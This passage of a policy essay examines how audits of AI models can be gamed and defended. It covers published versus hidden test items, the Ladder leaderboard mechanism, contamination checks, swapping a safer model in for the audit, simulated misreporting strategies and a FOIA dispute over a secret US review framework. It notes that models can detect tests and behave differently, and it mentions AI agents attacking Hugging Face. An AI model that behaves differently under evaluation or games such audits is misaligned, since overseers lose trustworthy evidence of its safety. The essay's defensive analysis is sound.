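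Barr calculated that new versions of three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, equivalent to about $115 billion. This increase comes from changing the models, not from publishing them, so it doesn't measure the effect of openness. The staff expected other changes to offset the increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm gaming does. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't quantify the effect.

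Barr's worry about slowness soon had some support. The Fed mostly reused its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). It also proposed to leave banks' buffers unchanged instead of updating them with the 2026 results. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted. The delay might happen only once, since the Fed was opening all its models to comment at the same time.

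The final rules are close to the proposal. The board approved them on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, told the press that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses.

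It is too early to tell whether Barr was right about gaming. All the large banks passed in 2026, but they had passed before publication too. An AI auditor has more reason to worry than the Fed, because a bank has to buy or sell assets to exploit a published model, while a developer may only have to add published test items to its training data. The comment process would also be too slow for test items that go out of date in months. An auditor could take comments once a year on its topics and scoring method, and still replace items whenever it likes.

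### Public topics and hidden items in AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works much like this. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes the categories and the standard for what counts as an unacceptable response. It wrote 24,000 prompts and split them evenly into a practice set for developers and a hidden set for the official test.

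The results are also coarse, with each model getting one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades depend on how a model compares with reference models, but Excellent requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses be unacceptable, or fewer than 12 on a test of 12,000 prompts. A developer can aim for the next grade, but it learns almost nothing about individual prompts from the grade it got.

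The practice set is a compromise that lets a developer find real weaknesses and lets outsiders judge whether the prompts are any good. But if the hidden prompts come from the same writers and follow the same patterns, training on the practice set will raise a model's grade more than its safety. Leitner and Williams warn of a similar problem with the Fed's hypothetical loan portfolios. Because banks know how the regulator will treat those portfolios, too many banks may invest in them. Practice prompts could likewise lead every developer to focus its safety work on the same examples.

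### China's published pass marks

China publishes much more of its scoring rule. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and grew out of a 2024 technical document called TC260-003. The 2024 document lists 31 risks and tells each company to build three banks of test questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
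|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Many of the risks are political, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", so a pass partly shows that a model censors political content effectively.

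The third bank is a clever addition because a model that passes the second test by refusing anything remotely sensitive would fail the third, which includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture. Because both pass marks are published, companies know their models must distinguish between the two kinds of question. They can still do this with filters, and the document requires a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Using a filter would be gaming in an audit of what the model can do, but it is accepted here because the government cares about what users see.

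Because the company writes its own questions, it can meet the minimum sizes with easy ones, and the published numbers wouldn't show it. Regulators therefore run their own tests before they approve a service, and they don't tell companies the questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies. An employee of a company in Hangzhou said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company talked to its peers, guessed what to adjust, and passed on the second attempt after a process that took months.

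One anecdote can't show how common this is, but it is a good example of what happens when feedback is too vague to act on. The company seems to have learned from other companies what the regulator wouldn't tell it, which probably favored companies with good connections. It is also unclear whether the company's changes fixed anything or just got it past the questions that other companies remembered.

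### Which parts of a test count as content

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a Stanford-led paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, argues for keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The paper uses "design" to mean what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Content includes the questions and answer keys, as well as the rule for marking answers and the formula that combines the marks into a score.

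Their model is the SAT, the US college admissions exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach to its face recognition tests. It often keeps the test images secret even after a test is over, but it publishes each vendor's results and analyses of errors, including demographic bias. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, publishes almost everything, so anyone can check the results and any developer can train on the questions.

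Secrecy creates its own problems, as with Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards. Scale writes the hidden questions, but it also sells training data to AI companies. If the questions resemble that data, its customers' models will have an advantage that outsiders can't see. SEAL publishes its general methods, but Truong and colleagues rate its design as less open than HELM's or NIST's.

A hidden test of AI needs more protection than an exam for people. Students forget most of an exam, but an auditor testing a model that runs on the developer's servers has to send it every question, and the developer can record them all. SEAL tries to deal with this by blocking models that may have seen its prompts.

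Truong and colleagues' argument for hiding the marking rule and the formula is less convincing. An outsider who knows that a model "passed" a safety test but not what a pass required has learned very little. They cite economic research in which an employer hides how it weights several measures of performance, which makes a risk-averse worker spread effort across all of them. That is a good reason to hide how many questions each topic will get. But an auditor could get a similar effect openly by failing any model that does badly on even one topic, so that the developer can't safely neglect any of them.

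A safety auditor would also find it hard to produce the kind of evidence that supports the SAT. The College Board can look up students' grades a year later, but the auditor may never learn whether a pass was a mistake. This makes it more important to publish the reasoning behind the test, including what the auditor tried that didn't work.

### How scores give away a hidden test

Even if nobody sees the questions, a developer can learn about them from its scores. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. Most will score slightly above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, so all 100 sets are a little better than chance, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The result will score about 71% on average, but it would score only about 50% on 200 new questions.

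Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a defense in their 2015 paper *The Ladder*, which was meant for machine-learning competitions. It works like this:

1. The organizer sets a step size, such as 5 percentage points.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organizer scores it on the hidden test.
3. If it beats the entrant's previous best by at least one step, the organizer reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
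4. Otherwise, the organizer just repeats the previous best.

Most of the random submissions would now get the same reply, so the developer couldn't tell which were slightly better than chance. With 5-point steps, a score can rise at most 20 times between 0% and 100% regardless of the number of attempts, which limits how much the developer can learn.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the best score reported will with high probability differ from the true performance of the best submission by no more than a constant multiplied by

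(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of hidden questions and k is the number of submissions. This holds even if the entrant chooses each submission after seeing all the previous replies. Leaving out the constant and using natural logarithms, the formula gives:

| Hidden questions | 10 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 12,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

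These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual errors would usually be much smaller, but the pattern is useful. Allowing 100 times as many attempts barely changes the bound, because k appears only inside the logarithm. The number of questions matters much more, since halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many. So an auditor with 12,000 hidden prompts that reports only clear improvements can set a fairly loose limit on attempts. An auditor with 200 should limit attempts strictly, because the formula guarantees practically nothing with so few prompts.

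Rounding every score can reveal more about individual questions than the Ladder does. If an auditor rounds to the nearest 5 points, a developer whose model scores close to 52.5% will see the reported score switch between 50% and 55% after tiny changes, and can use those switches to learn about individual questions. The Ladder avoids most of this by never reporting a decline or a small gain.

#### Trying many versions and keeping the best

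A developer can also pass by luck, without learning anything. The imaginary auditor from earlier fails any model that complies with more than 10 of 200 dangerous requests. Suppose a developer's model complies with 7% of such requests, or 14 of 200 on average. That model has about a 17% chance of passing. If the developer makes ten versions that are equally unsafe but fail on different requests, there is an 84% chance that at least one will pass.

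A final test that each developer can take only once would help. If the developer picks a version that got lucky in practice, that version still has only a 17% chance of passing the final, so the developer's overall chance falls from 84% to about 14%. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, similarly gives entrants scores during the competition but uses a hidden set of questions to decide the final ranking. Giving developers new questions for each attempt wouldn't help, because they aren't memorizing anything.

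The best-known evidence that companies do pick their best version comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Truong and colleagues note that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result, citing a count from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In that paper, Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions and withdraw the weaker ones. To see how much luck was involved, they submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

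They also studied what companies could learn from the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did no better on a test of general knowledge. The Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, not the live leaderboard, and that any company could test private versions. Those are fair points about the size of the effect, but the experiment still suggests that the model learned what ArenaHard rewards.

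Truong and colleagues conclude from the Arena that a test should hide its scoring formula. Hiding it would have done little about Meta's 27 versions, since a company can choose the highest of 27 scores without knowing how they were calculated. Publishing the number of attempts beside each result would be better. Readers could then see whether a company passed on its first attempt or its twenty-seventh, and developers would learn nothing about the questions.

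### Feedback for the developer

A developer that fails needs to know enough to repair its model. An auditor could give it:

| Feedback | What the developer can do | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Every question and response | Repair the exact failures, or patch only those | The whole test |
| An exact score for each topic | See where its model is weak, and measure small changes | A little more with each attempt |
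| A grade for each topic | See where its model is weak | Very little |
| Pass or fail only | Know that something is wrong | Almost nothing |

Grades by topic seem best for most audits. A developer who learns that its model failed on network break-ins knows where to look, and a competent safety team can then write its own test requests. A company told only that it failed may end up asking around, as the one in Hangzhou did. Exact scores are useful for scientific comparison, but the auditor can publish them once it stops using the questions.

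Sometimes telling the developer only the topic of a failure isn't enough, because the developer can't reproduce the failure or doesn't believe it. The auditor could then share a few of the failed requests and replace them in the test. If the model complied with 40 of 200 requests, sharing five of those 40 would mean writing five new ones. When retesting, the auditor should check whether the model has improved across the whole topic, since a developer that patched only those five would still have the other 35 failures.

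Full feedback makes sense if the auditor doesn't need to reuse the test, or if the topic is so narrow that the questions cover nearly all of it. If there are only 30 ways to ask a model for a particular kind of help and it refuses all 30, it doesn't matter much whether the developer memorized them.

### Releasing questions after the auditor retires them

Hidden questions become less secret each time a developer's servers process them, so an auditor should expect to replace them regularly. If an expert needs two hours to write and check a question, 200 new ones every quarter take 1,600 hours a year, or about one full-time job. That salary is a small expense for a government agency but a considerable one for a small nonprofit, which might do better to replace only a quarter of the test each time.

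New requests make results harder to compare with earlier ones. If the new requests are harder to refuse, a model that complies with 9% of them may look worse than one that complied with 6% of the old ones, even if it is no worse. The auditor can check for this by running both sets on the same models before it retires the old set.

Once a test set is retired, the auditor can publish it along with the models' responses and exact scores. Outsiders can then look for badly worded questions, wrong answer keys and topics that the auditor claimed to cover but hardly tested. Expecting this scrutiny gives the auditor a good reason to write the questions carefully. The auditor should wait to publish until every developer in the round has finished, or those tested last will have an advantage. Its contract also needs to give it the right to publish, because the terms of some embedded evaluations let the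 developer request redactions.

Later models may still learn the style of the test from published, retired questions. If the next set uses the same templates with different nouns, the auditor has effectively published that set too. The auditor should write new sets from scratch, or at least change the format and the kinds of situation they describe.

Some test questions should never become public. A realistic set of requests about making a pathogen more contagious, along with a model's correct answers, would be dangerous no matter how old it was. The auditor can give that material to an overseer with the right expertise and security. It can then publish the number of questions, their general topics, and how often the overseer disagreed with the auditor's marking.

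## Checking whether a model was tuned to the audit

An auditor that publishes test items or a pass mark needs a way to tell whether developers are exploiting them. The basic method is to test the model on something the developer didn't expect and see whether it does much worse. A test of this kind exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### Volkswagen and the published driving cycle

New car models must meet emissions limits before they can be sold in the United States. One of the laboratory tests, FTP-75, is a published sequence of speeds that the car drives on rollers. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on roads in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal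 limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit on FTP-75. The third car exceeded the limit only on a hilly route, so the roads alone couldn't explain the other two cars' emissions.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. According to a timeline from the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019), the organization that commissioned the tests wanted to show European legislators that low-emission diesels were feasible, so the engineers hadn't set out to catch anyone.

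The road tests revealed a problem but did not identify its cause. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014 but did not admit until September 2015 that its software detected the official test and turned emissions controls fully on only during that test. About 482,000 cars had the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

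Critics had called the EPA's existing emissions tests predictable and outdated (Krisher and Daly, 2015). On 25 September 2015, the agency wrote to manufacturers that it might also test their cars under other conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter (EPA, 2015). It didn't describe these tests. "They don't need to know," said Chris Grundler, the official in charge (Cook, 2015).

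California announced its own extra tests the same day. Within six weeks, the tests had revealed the same behavior in two models with larger engines, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015). Later that month, Volkswagen told the EPA that all its American diesels with those engines had contained such software since 2009. The tests worked, though California already had good reason to suspect these cars, and one of the two also failed a standard test.

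The EPA kept its published test, so manufacturers still knew what to design for. It also announced that it would run other tests, which may deter cheating, but didn't reveal their content. An AI auditor can likewise publish one test and announce that it will run others it keeps secret.

### Comparing published and held-out items

Suppose an auditor has published 500 dangerous requests and held out another 500. A model refuses 96% of the published ones and 90% of the others. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can calculate

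z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, p is the rate for both sets together (93%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests. This gives a z of about 3.7. If the model's true refusal rate were the same for both sets, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 5,000 tests.

With only 100 requests in each set, the same rates give a z of about 1.7. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference. The auditor needs about 280 requests in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

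#### When the published items are just easier

A large z shows only that the model does better on the published items, which may be easier. Published items can also be harder than held-out ones. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models averaged 68.3% on the published items and 72.0% on the held-out ones. A developer could have gained nearly four points by memorizing the published items, and its model still wouldn't have scored higher on them than on the held-out ones.

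Rewording a question can also change its difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' scores on original and reworded questions. On the HellaSwag test, even models that had not been trained on the test scored about 21 points higher on the originals, because rewording had made the questions harder for all models. The gap was as large as the one for models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test.

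Xiao and Cheng correct for this by subtracting the gap for a clean reference model. Suppose a model completed before the auditor published anything refuses 88% of the published requests and 84% of the held-out ones. The published requests then seem about 4 points easier, which leaves only 2 of the audited model's 6 points to explain. The reference model's gap is also uncertain, so z for those 2 points is only about 0.7, treating the two models' results as independent. That added uncertainty would lower z from 3.7 to about 2.2 even if the reference model had no gap. Using several reference models would help, preferably ones similar in ability to the audited model, since a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to show a difference.

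An auditor can avoid most of this trouble by writing 1,000 requests and choosing at random which 500 to publish. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the formula already allows for. The auditor should also run both halves on existing models before publishing anything, because clean models are harder to find later. In one set of 12 models that Xiao and Cheng examined, nine of 11 benchmarks had no clean model left to compare.

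Auditors can also estimate each item's difficulty from many models' answers. *GIM* (2026) did this for a benchmark with 615 public and 205 private items, and found no model with the advantage on public items that contamination would produce. But if every model had trained on the public items to a similar extent, those items would just appear easy.

#### What a held-out set can miss

Xiao and Cheng checked their method on small models that other researchers had trained on known material. It flagged at least 62% of the models in each group trained on the original test questions, and neither of the two models trained only on legitimate material. Two models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The method missed all eight models trained on reworded questions, although a comparison with newly written questions revealed that group's training.

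A model may already have read the material a private test is based on. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private genomics test based on published case reports. New questions can also follow such a familiar pattern that the model can answer them without reasoning. The paper recommends choosing in advance some changes that shouldn't affect a model's score, such as new names, different numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting scores with and without them.

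*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 89 programming tasks. Slight changes to the tasks lowered the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to the original tasks. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the similar drops in both models fit that explanation too. To separate the two explanations, the comparison needed a reference model known not to have been tuned to the original tasks.

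Reciting test items is much stronger evidence that a model was exposed to them. The same paper reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, answered one question from a coding test called HumanEval and then wrote out the next four in order, with the official solutions and even a typo. It reproduced 96% of the test this way, compared with 9% for a DeepSeek model. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the recitation shows that the test was in ERNIE's training data but not who put it there or why. A model that recites nothing may still have learned from the test.

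Even hidden tests can leak. When asked to list its instructions for a music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading rules. If both the published and the held-out items have leaked, comparing a model's scores on the two sets may show no gap.

### Scores gathering just inside the pass mark

The imaginary auditor passes a model that complies with at most 10 of 200 dangerous requests. If developers tune their models just enough to pass, unusually many will comply with 8, 9 or 10, much as Spanish firms gathered just below the revenue threshold. Suppose a smooth curve through the other results predicts four models in that range. Chance would produce seven or more about 11% of the time, so finding seven would prove little. Twelve would be hard to dismiss as chance, which would produce twelve or more only about once in 1,000 times. An auditor of frontier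 models might need years to collect enough results for this check.

A cluster also doesn't prove gaming, because a developer that repairs its model until it passes and then stops will end up in the cluster too. The auditor can distinguish repair from gaming by testing the models in the cluster on held-out requests. A repaired model should do about as well as before, or slightly worse if it passed partly by luck, while a tuned one should do clearly worse.

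### Comparing the audited model with the deployed one

A developer could give the auditor a safer version of its model than it gives customers. To check, the auditor can send the same requests through its audit access and through an ordinary customer account that the developer can't link to the auditor. If the audited version complies with 6 of 200 requests and the customer version with 24 of 200, a two-proportion z-test gives a z of about 3.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

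A difference between the two test results may have an innocent cause, such as an update between the tests or different safety filters, so the auditor should run both on the same day and ask which filters were active. A cryptographic hash can show that the developer deployed the same model file, but not that it used the same filters and instructions. Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody has switched anything.

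The customer account has to look ordinary. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's public advertising library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords they used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators would then have seen fewer scams without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

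### Gaming a series of reports

Some audits rely partly on figures that the company reports, and the auditor can check only some of the reports. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports one rate in each of 12 rounds. They gave it five ways to mislead the auditor:

- **Delay:** report the figure from two rounds ago.
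- **Drift:** add 5 percentage points to the true figure.
- **Cherry-picking:** calculate the figure in five defensible ways and report the highest.
- **Attrition:** add 5 points, but base the report on 100 people instead of 1,000.
- **Off-audit drift:** report honestly when the auditor will check, and add 5 points otherwise.

The auditor flags a report if it differs from the true figure by more than

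1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported rate and n is the number of people it covers. At a rate of 50%, this margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 9.8 points for 100. An exaggeration of 5 points is therefore obvious in a large report but hidden in a small one.

The table shows the average round in which each kind of auditor first caught the company. Rounds are numbered 0 to 11, and a run without detection counts as 12.

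| Strategy | One check | Every third round | Four random rounds | Every third round, with a minimum of 500 people | Two checks, then every round after a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

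Only the auditor with a minimum sample size caught attrition. The last auditor noticed the gap and started checking every round, but the gap always stayed within the wider margin. But the minimum sample size also flags honest reports about small groups.

The company knew the audit schedule, even when it was random, so nobody caught its drift outside the audited rounds. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random schedule private. A company that always exaggerated was caught in all 30 runs, and so was one that guessed which four rounds would be audited and was honest only in those. This is unsurprising, since the second company could escape only by guessing all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

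Repeated checks also produce false alarms. With four checks, sampling error alone led the auditor to flag an honest company at least once in 17–20% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to 4–7%, but the auditor that checked every third round then took until round 4.2, on average, to catch cherry-picking. The same problem arises when an AI auditor compares published and held-out items for many models and topics.

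These results follow largely from how Burnat and Davidson set up the simulation. They chose the sample sizes so that attrition would work, and they assumed that the auditor could learn the true figure exactly. The simulated companies faced no costs or penalties, so the simulation can't predict which strategy a real company would choose. The simulation is still a good reason to set a minimum sample size before developers start reporting.

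### Audits that allow for altered answers

An auditor often sees only the answers that the company sends, and changing a few of them can be enough to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit of whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers. Their solution goes like this:

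1. The auditor and the company agree on a much larger set of cases, such as 2,000.
2. The company records its model's answers to all of them and commits to those answers cryptographically.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to 400 randomly chosen cases. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the company from learning which ones.
4. The auditor includes a few cases whose real answers it already knows, for example from the company's public service. If any of these answers differ, it has caught the company.

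Suppose the auditor has five such check cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognized. In an ordinary audit, the auditor would catch the two changed answers only 2% of the time. If the company can't see which cases count, then by Godinot and colleagues' formula it could change about 220 of the 2,000 answers to have a 95% chance of passing. The auditor would then catch it about 37% of the time. Fewer changes might also be enough, so the real improvement may be smaller.

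In the experiments, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But on a hate-speech dataset in which one group made up only 8% of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 check cases. An AI auditor would also have to replace the whole set each time, because the developer sees all 2,000 requests.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes comparing the answers with what the auditor would expect from a plausible model. According to Godinot and colleagues, this works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects, so the auditor has to keep those expectations secret too. The proofs in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) cover every manipulation its formal model allows, but its experiments are synthetic and don't show how well the approach would work in a real audit.

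### What to do after a positive finding

A model that scores higher on published items than on held-out ones may have been deliberately tuned to the audit, but it may also have picked up the published items by accident from the web. Suppose 10% of models are deliberately tuned, 30% are accidentally contaminated and 60% are clean. If the check flags 80% of the tuned and contaminated models and 2% of the clean ones, only about 24% of the flagged models were deliberately tuned, so an auditor that accused every flagged developer of cheating would usually be wrong.

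The auditor can stop relying on the published items without knowing what caused the gap between the published and held-out scores. It should use the held-out score as the result, and test the model again with new requests if the gap might be due to chance or a difference in difficulty. A model with a failing held-out score fails the audit, even if the contamination was accidental.

The auditor needs the developer's records to find out the cause. It should ask the developer to search its training data for the published items and explain where they came from. Copies scattered through ordinary web pages suggest an accident, especially if the developer had tried to filter them out. A special training set of reworded audit questions would be much more suspicious, as would a filter that was active only during the audit. If the developer refuses to show its records, the auditor can report the refusal,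 but a refusal alone doesn't prove cheating.

Deadlines help investigators get a company's cooperation. After finding suspicious results in the larger engines, California gave Volkswagen 72 hours to arrange a meeting and said that information that saved the regulator work would count in the company's favor. For the smaller engines, it had given Volkswagen 45 business days to respond to the violations and later rejected its plan for fixing the cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. An AI auditor usually can't force a developer to cooperate, so its contract should set deadlines and guarantee access to the relevant records before the audit starts.

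Until the auditor knows the cause, it should publish the two scores, the number of items and the comparison with clean models, and say that it hasn't established why the scores differ. It should not impose a penalty for deliberate tuning without evidence of intent. A developer that failed to filter out audit material may still have broken an agreement to exclude it. Whether the cause was deliberate or accidental, the auditor should retest the corrected model on requests that neither the developer nor the earlier model has seen.

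## Holding secret audit criteria to account

An auditor that hides its test items and pass marks can catch developers that tune their models to the audit, but outsiders then have to take its verdicts on trust. When a model passes a secret audit, they can't tell whether it is safe or whether the auditor made a mistake, favored the developer, or failed to run the tests properly. The criteria may also be biased without the auditor noticing, as with the IRS's audits of Black taxpayers. A reviewer can check for these problems without publishing the criteria, though every method misses something.

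### The campaign to release the US framework

The US government has faced these suspicions since August 2026, when the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies on 4 August. Everyone else had to rely on leaks, such as those in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and requires models under review to be stored securely, with detailed logs of who uses them.

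In September, people familiar with the process told Axios that it was still unclear who reviews the models and how the government decides which ones to cover. A Semafor columnist suspected that officials weren't hiding much because they hadn't built much yet. If so, publishing the criteria would mainly show that the process is at an early stage.

People on the left and right complained that large companies had seen the rules first. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argued that the country can't win a race by telling only some competitors the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to the president on 9 September. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those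 companies, and said Congress needed to see it while writing its own AI rules. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they looked for, people will suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them. Cato would withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but would publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. Publishing the definition and the test topics seems right, but publishing the pass marks seems riskier.

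Events in June give the suspicion of favoritism some basis. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework, describes how the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and how the company responded by suspending two models worldwide. When one of them, Claude Mythos 5, came back, only "trusted partners" chosen by the government could use it at first. The government didn't say who they were or how it had picked them. It lifted the controls on 30 June. This doesn't prove that officials favored anyone, but outsiders can't rule it out.

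### The lawsuit and the government's refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked four agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group wanted the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

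Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to speed things up. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), only one agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had responded to the substance of the request by then, and it had said only that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest.

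The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the refusal:

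| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. The government said disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But the official who declined to "broadcast" the framework in August had implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the text later, which the classification rules allow in some circumstances.

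Exemption 3 covers information that another federal law protects, as the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) explains. The government cited a 2015 law that encourages companies to give it information about cyber threats. That law does not seem to cover a framework that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government said it derived the list of trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. This is probably its best argument for withholding the names.

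Exemption 5 protects some internal government communications, including legal advice, advice given before a decision, and communications with the president. The protection for pre-decision advice fits the May draft better than the finished framework. The protection for presidential communications can also cover finished documents, but showing the text to a group of companies may have weakened that claim.

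The government also said it couldn't separate out and release any part of any record. That is hard to believe about the framework, since Axios had already reported so much of it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

### Why the government might be right

The administration has explained itself badly, but there is a good case for some of the secrecy. A detailed scoring rubric would show adversaries which hacking skills to train into their own models and what the tests leave out. If the rubric covered attacks on power companies but not on hospitals, an attacker would know that the government had probably never checked what a newly released model could do to a hospital.

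The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too. A company with early access to a powerful hacking model is an obvious target for spies, who may find the company easier to break into than the developer. The list would also show who hadn't yet had a chance to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Because the framework is voluntary, companies that expect their customer lists to become public may stop providing them.

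The government can also argue that harmless facts become harmful in combination. The name of the office that stores a model, how long the office keeps it, and the rules on who can log in may each be useless to a thief, but together they could help the thief plan how to steal the model.

These arguments are much stronger for the rubric and the names than for the framework as a whole. A spy learns little from the definition of a covered model, and the government could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners and the number of partners in each industry. The secrecy also makes safety research harder. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that the people working on fixes can't know whether the government tests for this kind of failure, or whether their fixes conflict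 with its requirements.

### Whether exemption 7(E) could cover an AI audit

Another FOIA exemption, 7(E), deals directly with gaming. It covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement purposes if releasing them would disclose its investigative techniques and procedures. It also covers guidelines for investigations if their release "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". Courts don't demand much proof of that risk. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a case about the IRS's guidelines for settling tax disputes, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency needn't show that anyone would break the law, only that there was a reasonable chance of it.

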